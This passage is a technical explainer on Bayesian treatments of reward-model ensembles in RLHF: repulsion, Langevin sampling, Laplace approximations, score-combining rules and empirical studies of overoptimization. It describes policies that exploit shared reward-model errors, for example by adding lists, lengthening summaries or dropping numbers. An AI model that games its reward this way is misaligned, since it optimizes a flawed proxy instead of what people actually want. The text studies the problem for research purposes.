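The wider spread helped in some tests. When ensembles trained on handwritten digits were tested on a mixture of digits and unfamiliar letters, those with the wider spread had an error rate more than 15% lower than standard ensembles among predictions with at least 60% confidence. Their error on ordinary digits was about 0.2% higher. There was no clear difference with CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. In all these tests, the researchers used squared error on numerical targets, because the theory doesn't cover the log loss that reward models use.

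### Make members repel each other, or add noise

The methods so far train every member separately. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train the members together and push them apart. At each step, member i moves by

ε × [∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)],

where ε is the step size and k measures how similar two members are. The first term moves the member toward higher posterior probability, and the second moves it away from its neighbors. The members' distribution converges to the posterior as their number goes to infinity, provided that the steps are small and training runs long enough. A single member has no neighbors and simply ends at a peak. The result gives no error bound for ensembles of five or ten.

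Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, so keeping weights apart may not produce different predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repelling the members' outputs from each other on batches of training inputs. On a small regression problem, this version closely matched a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference, while plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights missed the uncertainty between two clusters of data.

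The advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 85.6% for the plain ensemble, 85.9% with one form of repulsion between weights and 84.9% with the same form between outputs. The researchers also tested how well each ensemble separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With repulsion between outputs, the score rose from 0.736 to 0.758 when detection used the members' disagreement, but fell from 0.843 to 0.791 when it used the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. Repulsion also requires the members to exchange information during training, so the developer can't train them separately.

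Langevin sampling adds random noise instead:

w ← w + ε ∇ log p(w | D) + √(2ε) × (standard bell-curve noise).

With small steps and a long enough run, the weights visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Unlike the linear-model proofs, this result doesn't require squared error or a bell-shaped posterior, so it applies to comparisons too. A fixed step size ε introduces some error. For a bell-shaped posterior of variance s², it gives a variance of s²/(1 − ε/(2s²)), which is about 5% too large when ε is a tenth of s². The run can also take too long, since in Wild and colleagues' experiments the noise didn't move members from one valley to another.

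### Versions for reward models

Most reward-model versions keep a large pretrained language model frozen and represent uncertainty only in a small part on top of it. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes an ensemble of small network heads, each penalized for moving away from its initial weights. It treats a randomly chosen head as a draw from the reward posterior. This is an anchored ensemble with the initial weights as anchors, so the initialization scale becomes the prior scale.

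For that to hold, the strength of the penalty has to match the variance of the initial weights. The loss in *RewardUQ* averages over n comparisons and adds (λ/d)‖θ − θ_init‖², where d is the number of weights in a head. Multiplying the loss by n shows that this penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance d/(2λn). If a developer keeps λ fixed while the dataset grows from 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, the implied prior variance falls by a factor of 4.4, but the variance of the initial weights stays the same. Developers usually tune λ for performance, which doesn't ensure that the two variances match.

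*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) also trains an ensemble of small heads. It describes the ensemble as an epistemic neural network, which is a network that takes a random index as an extra input. Here the index selects a head, so there are only as many reward functions as heads. Before training, these functions serve as draws from a prior, and a penalty keeps the weights near their initial values so that the functions stay different. The method adds no noise to the labels, so the spread across heads will tend to be too small where the comparisons are informative.

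Dwaracherla and colleagues used this network to decide which pairs of responses to send to a simulated judge, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. For each prompt, the smaller Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses. The method drew two reward functions from the network and sent the judge the response each one scored highest. It reached high win rates with far fewer comparisons than the best method that used a single reward estimate. This is good evidence that the network's uncertainty helps choose which comparisons to request, but it doesn't test whether the average of the network's reward functions is a posterior mean.

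The Laplace approximation takes a different route. It finds the posterior's peak by ordinary training and fits a bell curve there, using the curvature of the loss to set the width. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied it to LoRA adapters. They approximated the reward as linear in the adapter weights near the peak, which gives

r(x, y) ~ bell curve with mean r_peak(x, y) and variance gᵀΣg,

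where g lists how strongly each adapter weight affects the reward and Σ is the covariance of the fitted bell curve. The mean is the score of the ordinary reward model. Optimizing the posterior mean under this approximation is therefore the same as optimizing one conventionally trained network, and it offers no new protection against overoptimization. The benefits that Yang and colleagues report for a single network come from subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the score.

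They also combine the method with ensembles, treating the members' rewards as independent and calculating the variance of their average. If five members each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.2. With 100 members it would be 0.01, even though the comparisons haven't changed. A posterior that treats the members as rival hypotheses would instead have a variance of 1 plus the variance among their scores.

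The version that needs the least computation applies the Laplace approximation to a single linear head. In the full formula, each comparison narrows the posterior in proportion to σ′(lead), the slope of the preference curve at the predicted lead. This slope is 0.25 for equal scores and 0.045 for a lead of 3. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving the slope out to save computation. This is equivalent to setting the slope to 1, which gives each comparison at least four times its proper weight. In directions that the comparisons determine well, the standard deviation is therefore at most half its value under the full formula. The mean is again the score at the peak.

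*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes an approach that treats the reward as a random quantity and infers its posterior from a few demonstrations supplied at test time. The approach uses distributions for which this update has an exact formula.

### How far the mean moves

The earlier example with one weight and one comparison shows how these methods differ when the data are choices instead of numbers. A judge has picked A over B, and the prior on A's lead, w, is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Each member of the anchored ensemble draws an anchor a from that prior and minimizes −log σ(w) + (w − a)²/50. The table gives the results for infinitely many members.

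| Method | Mean lead | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble with a penalty toward zero | 2.29 | 0 |
| Laplace approximation | 2.29 | 2.85 |
| Anchored ensemble | 3.05 | 2.44 |
| Exact posterior, or Langevin sampling in the limit | 3.76 | 3.30 |

The Laplace approximation gives a reasonable spread but doesn't move the mean. Anchoring closes about half of the gap, because members with high anchors keep high leads while the comparison raises the leads of members with low anchors. The theorem that anchoring gets the mean right doesn't apply here, since the likelihood of a choice isn't Gaussian.

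With only a few members, much of that gain disappears. The average of five anchored members has a typical error of about 1.3, counting both bias and random variation, compared with 1.5 for the plain ensemble. With twenty anchored members, the error falls to 0.9. The plain ensemble's error is the same for every member, so adding members doesn't reduce it.

### The prior is still an assumption

Even a perfect sampler draws from a posterior that depends on the developer's choice of prior. In the example, doubling the prior's width roughly doubles the exact posterior-mean lead. Each lead is correct for its prior, and better sampling can't show which prior describes human preferences.

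None of these methods comes with evidence that its prior does. Yang and colleagues give the adapter weights a Gaussian prior centered on zero, which assumes that the true reward function is probably close, in those weights, to what the pretrained network would compute without adapters. Anchored heads get their prior from an initialization. Bobby He and colleagues acknowledge that practical models are always misspecified to some degree, and leave open how to choose a wide network's prior to reflect what people believe about the data. Wild and colleagues argue that modern machine learning violates the assumptions that justify Bayes' rule, so they treat the Bayesian posterior as one of many reasonable ways to balance fit against distance from a reference distribution.

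A developer can at least check what a prior implies. If the prior gives the difference in reward between two typical responses a standard deviation of 5, then for half of all pairs, at least 97% of judges should prefer the same response. With a standard deviation of 10, the figure is 99.9%. The developer could collect repeated judgments on a sample of pairs to see whether people agree that often, and adjust the prior's scale if they don't.

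That check covers only the kinds of responses that people have judged. The prior also determines how rewards extrapolate to other kinds, and it can get this wrong even if its scale is right, as the earlier straight-line prior on answer length did.

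## Choose between the mean and a penalty for disagreement

Suppose ten reward models score a response, and eight give it 2 while two give it −2. An optimizer needs a single reward, so the developer has to decide how much the two low scores should count. The mean is 1.2, which would make this a fairly good response. A developer who takes the disagreement as a warning would give the response a reward lower than 1.2.

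### Three rules for combining scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* defines three rules. The table applies them to the ten scores.

| Rule | Reward | Value for the ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the members' scores | 1.2 |
| Minimum (worst case) | lowest of the members' scores | −2 |
| Mean with a variance penalty | mean − λ × variance | −0.22 for λ = 0.5 |

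The variance of 2.84 here is the sum of squared deviations divided by M − 1. Some papers divide by M, which gives 2.56. Other variants include the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, both of which Eisenstein and colleagues tried.

The mean is the right reward if the ensemble members represent equally probable hypotheses and the developer cares only about the average result. But one member that badly overrates a response can raise the mean by itself.

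The minimum protects against this if at least one member doesn't overrate the response. But it ignores every score except the lowest, so the response above would still get −2 if nine other members had given it 2. Adding members also tends to lower the minimum, even though the evidence hasn't changed. If the members' scores are draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the distribution's mean, and the lowest of a hundred is 2.51 below. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall than the other rules they tried.

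A variance penalty lets the developer set the degree of caution through λ. The penalty treats unusually high scores the same as unusually low ones, which can give absurd results. Suppose all ten members score response C at 0, while nine score response D at 0 and the tenth scores it at 10. No member scores D below C. But D has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10, so with λ = 0.5 its reward is −4, and optimization favors C, whose reward is 0. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

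### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They start with a probability distribution p over the reward r of a response, which could be a posterior or simply the members' scores with equal weights. They then imagine an adversary who can replace p with a worse distribution Q, but has to pay for the change in proportion to its KL divergence from p. The response's value is what remains after the adversary has done its worst:

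value = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the adversary's best choice,

Q(r) = p(r) e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)].

This moves probability toward low rewards. To find the value, take the logarithm of Q/p, which is −r/β − log C. Averaging that over Q gives the KL divergence, so the adversary's payment is

β KL(Q ‖ p) = −E_Q[r] − β log C.

Adding E_Q[r] cancels the first term and leaves

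value = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

For the ten scores with β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the low score from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average reward to −1.73. Adding the adversary's KL penalty of 1.27 gives a value of −0.46.

When β is very large, any change costs too much, so the adversary leaves p alone and the value is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the value is the minimum. If p is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary lowers its mean by σ²/β and pays half of that, so the value is

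μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The table compares it with the exact formula for the ten scores. The last column uses an optimistic formula that Hahami and colleagues also derive.

| β | Exact pessimistic value | Bell-curve formula | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 | 1.94 |

At β = 0.25, the bell-curve formula gives a value far below −2, the lowest of the ten members' scores. No reweighting of those scores could average below −2, so the extra pessimism comes entirely from wrongly assuming a bell curve, which at this variance includes rewards well below −2.

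### Why the "Bayesian" formula rewards uncertainty

The optimistic formula is the same expression with the signs reversed, β log E_p[e^(r/β)]. Hahami and colleagues present it as the Bayesian way to use an uncertain reward. If that were right, a developer with an exact posterior should prefer responses whose reward is uncertain to responses with the same mean reward and no uncertainty, which contradicts the expected-reward argument for using the plain mean.

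The formula comes from a method of treating reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, introduces an extra yes-or-no variable O that records whether a choice is "optimal". Hahami and colleagues define its probability as

p(O = 1 | r) = e^(r/β),

after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. When the reward is known, Bayes' rule gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), given that O = 1. This is the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem, so the definition seems harmless. When the reward is uncertain, however, the same steps average e^(r/β) over the posterior, and the optimistic formula follows.

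Expected reward is linear in r, so the expected-reward argument first replaces r with r̄. The exponential appears only when we then solve for the best policy, which weights responses by e^(r̄/β). Averaging e^(r/β) over the posterior instead would make sense if it were the probability of a real event that the developer wanted to bring about, but O is only a mathematical device.

The difference can change which response is chosen. At β = 1, the disputed response has an expected reward of only 1.2, but its optimistic value is 1.78, so it beats a response that every member scores at 1.5. Assuming that O = 1 also raises the probability that the disputed response is worth 2 from 80% to 99.5%, as if choosing the response were evidence that it is good.

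Levine describes the same problem for actions with random outcomes, where exact inference "creates risk seeking behavior". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the inference biases the predicted outcomes toward favorable ones. Levine corrects this with a variational method that leaves the outcome probabilities unchanged. If we apply the same restriction to the posterior over rewards, the optimistic formula turns back into the plain mean.

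The exponential also isn't the probability that a response is the best one. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes this point about the approach in general. Eight of the ten members score the disputed response higher than the one worth 1.5, so it has an 80% probability of being better. With equal starting probabilities, the optimistic formula gives it a probability of 57%.

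Optimism is useful when an agent can learn from its choices. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses the same kind of expression in an exploration method whose inventor first derived it from a risk-seeking utility. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives either 2 or −2, the same amount every time, but the agent doesn't know which. An agent with many rounds to play should try the unknown action once, because it loses at most 3 compared with the familiar action and may gain 1 in every round. A developer who optimizes against a fixed ensemble never observes the true reward, and so has nothing to gain from this kind of exploration.

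### Aversion to risk

A risk-neutral developer with an exact posterior has no reason to penalize disagreement either. Suppose the alternative to the disputed response is a familiar one that all ten members score at 1. The familiar response ranks higher under both the minimum and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, but choosing it lowers the expected reward by 0.2. A developer who accepts that reduction must either dislike risk or distrust the posterior.

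Disliking risk is reasonable when a bad response does more harm than a good one does good, as with medical advice. One way to represent this is to maximize the expected value of −e^(−r/β) instead of r, which makes losses count for more than equal gains. The certain reward that is exactly as good as an uncertain one is then

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

the same as the adversary's formula. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, studies this equivalence in decision theory. A chooser who distrusts the probabilities and one who trusts them but has this utility make the same choices among options whose only uncertainty is which hypothesis is true. The formula therefore can't tell a developer which of the two reasons applies.

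The risk-averse reading helps in judging whether a given β is sensible. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL coefficient for the adversary as well, to avoid tuning another setting, though they note that the two need not be equal. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, a response with a 99.9% chance of a reward of 2 and a 0.1% chance of a reward of −2 would have a value of −1.93, and few developers are that averse to risk. The bell-curve formula would set λ to 50, whereas *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n selection and 0.1 in a reinforcement-learning test. The KL coefficient controls how far the policy may move from its starting point, and there is no obvious reason why it should also measure aversion to risk.

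A penalty on each response can also overstate the risk of the whole policy. Suppose two reward functions are plausible. An unfamiliar answer to one prompt is worth 3 under the first function and −1 under the second, and the reverse is true of an unfamiliar answer to another prompt. Each answer has a minimum of −1, so the worst-case rule would replace both with familiar answers worth 0.5 each, for a total of 1. But the two unfamiliar answers total 2 whichever function is true, so using both carries no risk to the total.

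Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid this by looking for the worst plausible reward function for the policy as a whole. They prove their method is less conservative than penalizing each response separately. The method suits a developer who cares about total performance, but not one who wants to avoid even one disastrous answer.

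### Distrust of the posterior

There is more reason for distrust with deep ensembles, since their mean can differ from the posterior mean and the posterior itself may rest on a wrong prior or likelihood. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give a formal basis for such caution when a decision maker, such as a policymaker with several climate models, fears that none of the models is correct. Their criterion also includes probabilities that none of the models gives, with a penalty on each that grows with its distance from the nearest model.

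In their framework, a decision maker with no fear of misspecification takes the worst case over the models alone. The minimum is the most pessimistic of the three rules, but it still relies on at least one member's score not being too high. If the true reward is −10 and the members' scores range from −2 to 2, the minimum is 8 too high.

The adversary of Hahami and colleagues has the same limitation when p consists of the members' scores. It can change the probabilities of those scores but can't introduce a new score, because the KL divergence would then be infinite. If all ten members score a response at 2, its value is 2 for every β. A penalty for disagreement therefore doesn't correct an error that all the members share.

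Distrust of the ensemble justifies penalizing disagreement only if the ensemble overrates responses more where its members disagree more. There is some reason to expect this, because a small ensemble's mean has more random error where the spread is larger, and an optimizer exploits that error. Members also tend to disagree more where their errors are larger, as Singh found for robot forecasts.

In such cases a penalty can stand in for the shrinkage that a correct posterior would apply. The two responses in the earlier example had scores of 2 and 3, noise variances of 0.25 and 4, and posterior means of 1.6 and 0.6. If the members' variance equals the noise variance, any λ above 0.27 ranks them correctly. No single λ reproduces both posterior means, because the first response needs λ = 1.6 and the second needs λ = 0.6, but a rough correction may be enough for a developer who only needs the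 ranking.

### The cost of avoiding unfamiliar responses

Members usually disagree most about responses unlike those in the comparisons, and some of these responses are better than any the judges have seen. A heavy penalty rules out the good ones along with the bad. Zhang and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can keep the optimizer from finding a good policy. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) raises a similar concern that pessimism may harm generalization in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets.

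*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback of penalizing disagreement with a choice between two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and all the data come from that machine. The members of an ensemble trained on these data disagreed roughly ten times as much about the other machine's payout. With a large enough penalty, an agent therefore always plays the familiar machine, even if the other one pays out every time. An agent that maximized expected reward under the ensemble tried the unfamiliar machine and then settled on whichever was better. This agent did slightly worse than the cautious one when the unfamiliar machine was worse, and much better when that machine was better.

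Ni and colleagues' method, based on this principle, was competitive with leading conservative methods across 33 standard datasets and set new records on seven of them. It did best on low-quality data, where the familiar options are least worth keeping.

Much of the benefit in the slot-machine example comes from having 100 plays in which to try the unfamiliar machine and switch back. A reward-model developer usually can't do this during optimization. If a player had to commit to one machine, and the posterior mean for the unfamiliar one was also 50%, avoiding it would not lower their expected winnings. Caution therefore sacrifices less in a single round of optimization than these results suggest. It sacrifices more if the developer plans to collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's responses, because a policy that avoids unfamiliar responses will never produce the ones from which the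 reward model could learn most.

### Estimating the penalty from a few members

Even a well-justified penalty needs an estimate of the spread, and small ensembles estimate it poorly. For draws from a bell curve, the relative error of the estimated variance is √(2/(M − 1)), which Hahami and colleagues put at about 71% for five members. They still recommend the bell-curve formula for small ensembles, because the exact formula also depends on finer details of the distribution that five scores can't show. The exact formula also tends to give too high a value, since a small ensemble often misses the unfavorable hypotheses. If a response has an 80% chance of being worth 2 and a 20% chance of being worth −2, five exact posterior draws will all be 2 about a third of the time, and there will be no disagreement to penalize.

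An optimizer can exploit errors in the variance as well as errors in the mean. In the earlier example of 1,000 uncertain candidates and one familiar response, the plain mean of five posterior draws almost always selected an uncertain candidate. Subtracting half the true variance would reduce this to about 33% of the time, but subtracting half the estimated variance reduces it only to about 84%, because the five members usually happen to agree on a high score for some of the 1,000 candidates. Reducing the relative error of the variance to 10% would take about 200 members.

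## Optimize against the mean and measure overoptimization

If the mean of a reward-model ensemble were a posterior-mean reward, its score for the optimized responses would match the gold reward on average, however hard the developer optimized, and stronger optimization would never lower the expected gold reward. Since 2023, several research groups have optimized against averaged reward models. This usually produced better responses than optimizing against a single member, but in several experiments the gold reward eventually fell as optimization continued.

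### What to look for

A score can differ from the gold reward in scale or in ranking. In the earlier example with 100 responses, the raw score overestimated the chosen response's reward by more as the search widened, so it wasn't a posterior mean. But the true reward also kept rising, and halving every score removed the overestimate. When the gold reward falls, rescaling doesn't help, because the reward model is ranking the top responses wrongly.

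A fall in the gold reward is also easier to detect than a gap between it and the ensemble's score. Experiments often report the two in different units, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. If the ensemble's score rises while the gold reward falls, they diverge whatever the units.

A single fall in the gold model's score could still be bad luck, because the guarantee averages over all the reward functions the posterior allows, and an experiment usually has only one gold model. Repeated falls in different studies are harder to explain by chance.

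An ensemble's size may also explain why it beats one of its own members. Five members have five times the parameters of one, and larger reward models give higher gold rewards anyway. The fairer comparison is with a single reward model that has as many parameters as all the members together.

### Clean and noisy labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model 7 billion. Each ensemble normally had five reward models of the same size (7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters) that differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. The researchers trained them on pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, labeled by the gold model. In a second version of the dataset, they flipped 25% of the labels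 to imitate disagreement among human judges.

The paper used best-of-n, with n up to 12,500 (a KL divergence of about 8.4), and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that changes the policy in many small steps. Most PPO runs stayed below a KL divergence of 150, but this figure isn't comparable to the best-of-n one because the paper calculates KL differently for the two methods.

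Under best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter members, ensembles raised the final gold reward over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Optimizing the minimum across members or penalizing their variance didn't cause overoptimization in either case. Optimizing the mean caused it only with noisy labels, where the gold reward rose and then fell. The paper says that the mean "is not a conservative optimization technique".

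This fits the linear models discussed earlier, where the plain ensemble mean was a posterior mean with noise-free labels but not with noisy ones. The clean-label result only weakly supports the mean, though, because the researchers found overoptimization by best-of-n difficult to observe without label noise, even with single reward models.

The noisy-label result also doesn't isolate the ensemble's own error. Flipping a quarter of the labels gives every comparison a 75% chance of favoring the better response, however far apart the two responses are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if A beats B and B beats C with 75% probability each, A should beat C with 90% probability rather than 75%. The flipping therefore makes the likelihood wrong, and optimizing against even an exact posterior mean might have led to overoptimization.

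Under PPO, a single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. The ensemble's minimum and the variance penalty avoided overoptimization with a coefficient of 0.01, without notably lowering the gold reward. With noisy labels, the mean gave its highest final gold reward at a coefficient of 0.1. The table shows how often the gold model scored a response from the final policy trained against an ensemble higher than one from the final policy trained against a single reward model. These comparisons used noisy labels and λ = 0.5 for the variance penalty.

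| Parameters per member | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Optimizing the mean provided most of the ensemble's benefit under best-of-n but much less under PPO. With the smallest ensemble members, PPO on the mean was no better than PPO on a single reward model.

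Optimizing the mean with PPO also led the policy toward responses that the members disagreed about. The variance among members almost tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels it started much higher and still grew by a factor of about 2.5, whereas it grew by about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1.

A posterior mean does not depend on the spread of the members' rewards, so growing disagreement is not in itself a failure. But if the members were independent posterior draws, a threefold rise in their variance would make the random error of a five-member mean about 1.7 times as large, and the optimizer could exploit that error. The fall in gold reward could come from this error or from errors that all the members share. Rescoring the optimized responses with newly trained members, as suggested earlier, would help distinguish the two.

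The study didn't compare an ensemble with a single model of equal total size. Part of its case for ensembles is that fine-tuning five copies of a pretrained model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one. It also found that ensembles still helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters.

### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

All the ensemble members in that study started from the same pretrained network. To test how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. They could then build a five-member ensemble either from five fine-tuning runs of one pretrained network or from one run of each of five pretrained networks. For two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and helpful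 dialogue, the reward models learned from human comparisons, so the label noise was real.

On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate. The 3-billion-parameter models that scored summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, and 26% if they didn't.

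As described earlier, a 3-billion-parameter model overestimated the value of the summaries it chose. The table shows how much of this overestimate disappears when models with different fine-tuning seeds rescore those summaries, and how much more disappears only when the rescoring models have different pretraining seeds.

| Summaries to choose from | Removed by other fine-tuning seeds | Removed only by other pretraining seeds |
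|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Both parts grow as the search covers more summaries. Single posterior draws would also show the first part, and averaging many of them would remove it. But an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed keeps the second part no matter how many members it has. The pretraining seed carries no information about what people prefer, so a mean that depends on it this much is hard to regard as the expected reward given the evidence. Larger models didn't remove the problem. At 64 summaries, the two parts totaled 0.28 for the 220-million-parameter models, 0.56 for the 770-million ones and 0.53 for the largest.

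Averaging did improve the results. When the best of 64 summaries was selected using a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, it scored higher than a summary from the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger T5 reward model that served as the evaluator. This rose to 87.3% with the mean over fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with the mean over pretraining seeds. The mean was usually the best rule for combining scores, or close to it. These gains are compatible with the noisy-label result above, because choosing among 64 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 3.2, far less than the 8.4 reached in the other study.

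Reinforcement learning pushed the policies much further. In theory, lowering the KL coefficient should never reduce the expected true reward of a policy that is optimal for a posterior mean. Let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for a larger coefficient β₁ and a smaller one β₂, let J₁ and J₂ be their posterior-mean rewards, and let K₁ and K₂ be their KL divergences. Since each policy is the best for its own coefficient,

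J₁ − β₁K₁ ≥ J₂ − β₁K₂ and J₂ − β₂K₂ ≥ J₁ − β₂K₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives K₂ ≥ K₁, and the second then gives J₂ ≥ J₁. The next table shows the evaluator's results for helpful dialogue with 220-million-parameter reward models.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Mean over fine-tuning seeds | Mean over pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
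| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The evaluator's reward fell in all three columns, though later and less steeply for the ensembles. So averaging over pretraining seeds was a large practical improvement, but the mean at this size still didn't behave like a posterior mean. With members of 770 million or 3 billion parameters, the evaluator's reward for the mean over pretraining seeds kept rising over the whole range of coefficients tested.

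### Five small models or one larger one

Eisenstein and colleagues' published results allow a rough comparison of ensembles with single models of equal total size, though that wasn't the study's aim. Five members of 770 million parameters each have 3.85 billion in total, compared with 3 billion for the single model. The first two rows of the table give win rates over the starting policy, and the last two give the evaluator's reward at the lowest KL coefficient used for both sizes.

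| Task | Five models, fine-tuning seeds | Five models, pretraining seeds | One 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Dialogue, reinforcement learning | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

The single model did better than the mean over fine-tuning seeds in every row. It was slightly ahead of the mean over pretraining seeds in two rows and behind it in the other two, most clearly in reinforcement learning on summaries. At the next size down, one 770-million-parameter model beat the mean of five 220-million-parameter models on both tasks and with both optimizers, even when the five had different pretraining seeds.

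These results broadly agree with the theory that averaging random-feature models has the same effect as using a wider one. They also weaken the case for a Bayesian explanation of the ensemble's advantage, since a single larger network gives much of the same benefit without averaging over hypotheses. An ensemble may still be sensible for a developer who has no larger pretrained model.

### Mistakes that every member makes

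Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the optimized policies exploited the whole ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favor lists. After reinforcement learning against the mean over pretraining seeds, roughly half of the responses contained one. The same happened with three of the five members when the researchers optimized against each one separately.

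Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original. Judges had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the optimized policies went far beyond anything in the comparisons. On the third task, news summarization, the reward was for factual consistency with the article. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Every ensemble member showed the same tendency, and ensembles improved the results only a little.

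Adding members or penalizing disagreement doesn't correct errors that all the members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as the ensemble grows, the optimized policy converges to the best policy for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

### Whether disagreement tracks error

An ensemble could still help the developer spot errors if its members disagreed more where their mean was wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tested this before anyone had studied ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons of summaries in their dataset and treated its preference probabilities as the truth. They then drew labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data. Unlike flipped labels, labels drawn this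 way are consistent with the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

For each pair of summaries, the researchers compared the variance of the members' predicted probabilities with the error of the ensemble's prediction. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. They judged these uncertainty estimates unreliable, although even exact posterior draws wouldn't give a correlation of 1. They suspected that the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model, which is consistent with what Eisenstein and colleagues later found.

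Using the ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to label didn't help either. After 4,096 labels, the reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Dwaracherla and colleagues later had more success with an ensemble of small heads, but they chose between newly generated responses rather than from a fixed set.

The weak correlation concerns the ensemble's spread, not its mean. The averaged probabilities were well calibrated on human comparisons, including comparisons of news summaries unlike the training data. But Gleave and Irving didn't optimize a policy, so their study doesn't show whether the mean would have stayed accurate on optimized responses.

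### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models on every response takes a lot of compute. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposes averaging the members' weights into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single member. Ramé and colleagues fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained language model, with slightly different learning rates and other settings, different data orders, and starting points taken from different stages of an earlier training run.

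Averaging the members' weights differs from averaging their scores when the network isn't linear in its weights. Suppose a tiny network computes the reward a × b × x from an input x and two weights, a and b. Members with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the reward x, so their mean score is also x. But their averaged weights are (0, 0), which give zero reward for every input. Members with weights (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) both give 0.99x, and their averaged weights give x, which is almost the same.

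Weight averaging works only if the members lie close together in one basin of good solutions, and shared pretraining keeps them there. Wilson and Izmailov's Bayesian case for deep ensembles depends instead on members ending up in different basins. The success of weight averaging therefore suggests that much of the practical benefit of combining reward models doesn't come from exploring several peaks of a posterior.

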